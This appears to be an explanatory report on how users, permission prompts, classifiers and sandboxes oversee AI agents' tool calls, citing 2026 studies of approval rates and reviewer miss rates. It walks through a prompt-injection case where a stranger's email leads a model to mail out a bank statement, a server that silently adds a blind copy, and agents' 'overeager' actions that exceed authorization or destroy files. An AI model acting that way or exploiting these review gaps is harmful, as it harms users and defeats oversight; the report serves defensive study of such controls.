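For companies, schema typing improved more than the other controls, because Enterprise administrators can now use parameter constraints to narrow the values that someone else's tool accepts. In earlier interfaces, whoever wrote the tool decided those values. Users with personal accounts can't set these constraints, so they still get the schema as the publisher wrote it.

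Hosted connectors have better authentication scopes than most local servers, because accounts are usually connected through OAuth and the user sees what the service requests. Even some large mail providers are exceptions. ChatGPT's plugin for iCloud Mail uses an app-specific password, which the user creates in their Apple account, so there are no OAuth scopes to narrow. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to check the scopes on every tool call and to validate all inputs on the server. Even when OpenAI's cloud delivers the right token, it can't make the server perform those checks.

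Identity checks and continuous review give users more reason to trust a listed server than an npm package name does, and someone can now switch off a bad server. The code still runs where the vendor can't see it, as plugin code did in 2023. Permission prompts have become easier to adjust, but the defaults let more calls through than they did when developer mode launched.

The vendor's controls also cover only its chat products. The rules an administrator sets for custom servers in ChatGPT don't directly govern Codex on the command line or in a code editor. A company that has restricted its mail server in ChatGPT must set a separate policy for Codex, or an employee may be able to connect the same server there without those restrictions.

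## Do users read permission prompts?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that users of coding agents approve almost every permission prompt and miss most of the dangerous commands. In a simulation of everyday tasks such as email and travel, people did much better, though they still approved many actions they hadn't asked for.

### What an approval can establish

An approval is good evidence of consent only if the user saw the call, understood it and could judge its effect. Suppose the user has asked for a summary of new mail, and a stranger's message has led the model to call `send_email`. One application might show this prompt:

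```
Example Mail wants to use send_email.
[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

Another might show this one:

```
Send this email?
To:    collect@example.net (you have never written to this address)
Text:  Account statement for October. Opening balance ...
You asked for: a summary of new mail
```

Someone who approves the first prompt knows only that an email will be sent. The second takes a few seconds to read and gives the user enough information to decide whether to refuse. But neither prompt can show a blind copy that the server adds afterwards, as postmark-mcp did.

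A request to send an email is easy to judge from the prompt, because the call contains the recipient and the text. Coding agents often ask to run shell commands, whose effects may depend on files the prompt doesn't show. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which rebuilds a program. In one project the command deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because that project's build file defines "clean" that way. A user could read the whole command and still not know which would happen.

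*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. Some reports fall into both groups. Nobody files a report when a prompt prevents damage, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail.

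Sometimes the expected prompt never appears. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without prompting the user. A draft does little harm, but users could rule out such exceptions only by blocking the tool.

### Approval rates in coding agents

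Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect reviewer might have approved about as many. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, which suggests that they paid more attention to plans, which are written in prose, than to permission prompts. But they may have rejected some plans because they preferred another approach, so the difference is not an exact measure of attention.

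Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users seem to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, summarizing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

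People describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. The true share of careful readers is probably lower, because people tend to overstate their diligence and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and social media.

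### Two experiments with unwanted actions

Approval rates don't show what people miss, so Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

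The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *habituation*, in which people stop paying attention to a warning they see repeatedly. But habituation explains only part of the result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. They also caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so human review added almost nothing to it.

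Anthropic published these results to justify showing fewer prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't hurt them, so an engineer working on their own company's systems might well do better.

The other experiment is closer to the email example. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, calendar, travel and payments. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money,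 sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The group that decided on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others, so its members were clearly reading. Their choices also make some sense:

| Action the user hadn't asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
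| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% |

Excluding the airport call, which few people would mind, the approval rate for these extra actions falls to about 32%. That is still high for deletions and private messages.

The group that wrote its own rules did worst. Its members set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were prompted about. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because this group saw prompts only in the categories it had set to "ask". Setting a cautious-sounding rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

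Yan's participants refused about 60% of unwanted actions when they had to decide on each one, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands. The studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the gap. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, and there were at most 18 of them. Users probably read a short, clear prompt about a familiar matter much more carefully than a shell command that follows dozens of others.

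### Builders who wanted fewer prompts

Some builders of custom GPTs asked on OpenAI's forum how to stop the confirmation prompts. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, several complained that the prompts made voice conversations impractical, until one of them found the flag that lets users choose "always allow". The GPT in *API permissions asked every time for GPT action* only fetched the latest news, so repeated prompts do seem excessive there. In *Always allow button not displayed*, another builder wanted a single approval per session and was told that users' safety matters more than builders' convenience.

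These threads are weak evidence because they contain only a handful of people, all of them developers, and someone who is happy with a prompt has little reason to post about it. They do show that some honest developers with ordinary products push to remove prompts.

### The argument over human confirmation

Prompts are easiest to justify for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a contract or deleting an archive. An application that asks only about these rarely interrupts the user, and one refusal can prevent a serious loss. The user may also have information that no software has, for example that Anya has changed jobs and her old employer now reads her mail. Prompts also assign responsibility, because they leave a record of who authorized the action. Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

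Permission prompts fail when they are frequent or hard to read, and they work poorly for long tasks. Digital Watch reports that the longest unattended runs in Claude Code exceed 40 minutes. If such a run needs approval in the third minute, it waits until the user comes back, so users have a strong reason to turn prompts off before they leave.

The point about responsibility can also count against prompts. If a user approves `python3 setup.py` and the script deletes their files, the log records their approval. Responsibility then moves from the company that designed the prompt to a user who couldn't have known from it what the script would do. Users also may not notice that they are letting through unwanted actions. Yan's three groups felt about equally in control, although the third had let through many more.

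For routine coding, the case against relying on prompts seems much stronger. Prompts are worth keeping for a few consequential calls with readable arguments, such as an email to a new address.

### Asking only before write actions

OpenAI took roughly this approach with Operator, its 2025 agent for using websites. The company ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, and required safeguards such as explicit confirmation for risky ones like completing a purchase. Most practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues already make a similar distinction, with 76.6% saying they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely.

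Fewer prompts should mean less habituation, but the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session suggests this alone isn't enough. The application also needs to know which tools write. When the server's label can't be trusted, a model can judge this from the tool's definition. Yan built such a classifier and tested it on 120 tools, deliberately including difficult cases. Under a simulated rule that forbade one kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

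A rule that covers only writes would also have missed Rehberger's 2023 demonstration, which only read data.

### Classifiers that approve or hold a call

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a language model classifier decides whether to allow risky calls instead of the user. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged calls. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or Claude's explanations. In the email example, it would receive the request for a summary and the call that sends a bank statement to an unknown address, but not the stranger's message, so instructions in that message couldn't influence it directly. If the classifier blocks the call, Claude has to find another way or ask the user.

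OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, for when the agent requests permission to leave its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI's accuracy figure below comes from Vaughan (2026), *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*. "Overeager" actions are attempts to help that exceed what the user authorized.

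| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code classifier | The same commands | 11% |
| Claude Code classifier, first version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code classifier, first version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code classifier, after improvements | Attacks designed by Apollo Research | 7% |
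| Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's test of overeager actions | 9.7% |

The first version of Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. Its 17% miss rate is the most realistic number in the table but the least precise, because it comes from only 52 cases and the true rate could easily be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A vague request like "deal with my inbox" would probably make consent just as hard to judge.

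Wu and colleagues independently tested auto mode on tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also destroyed files. The agent caused harm in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without any approval step. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the rate may not apply to Anthropic's own setup. But no reviewer can judge an effect that the command doesn't reveal. Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. Caper cut the rate of harm to 7.8% and wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. It wouldn't work for `send_email`, because a sent message can't be taken back after a trial run.

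The underlying model may matter more than the reviewer in preventing prompt injection. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and even without permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded. Auto-review made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

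Classifiers are quickly replacing prompts. In OpenAI's example from its own use of Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have needed a person's approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven, and the agent stopped to ask a person only three times. Auto mode became the default on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and by November interactive sessions started in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who connect a mailbox to Claude may therefore no longer see a prompt before each risky call. The MCP specification still recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls, which is hard to do when the user never sees them.

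### Hard limits on what a tool can reach

A sandbox reduces the number of decisions anyone has to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. In OpenAI's example, the other 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for fixed limits on files, network access and running programs, instead of relying only on prompts or the model's judgment.

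Such a limit blocks everything it covers, however misleading the text the model has read, so it has no miss rate as a classifier does. Its failures come from what it doesn't cover. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, which run directly on the user's computer.

Limiting who the mail assistant can write to without asking could make its prompts more useful. The application could let `send_email` reach people the user has written to before and ask only about new addresses. The stranger's request for a bank statement would then trigger one of the few prompts the user sees that week, with an unfamiliar address at the top.
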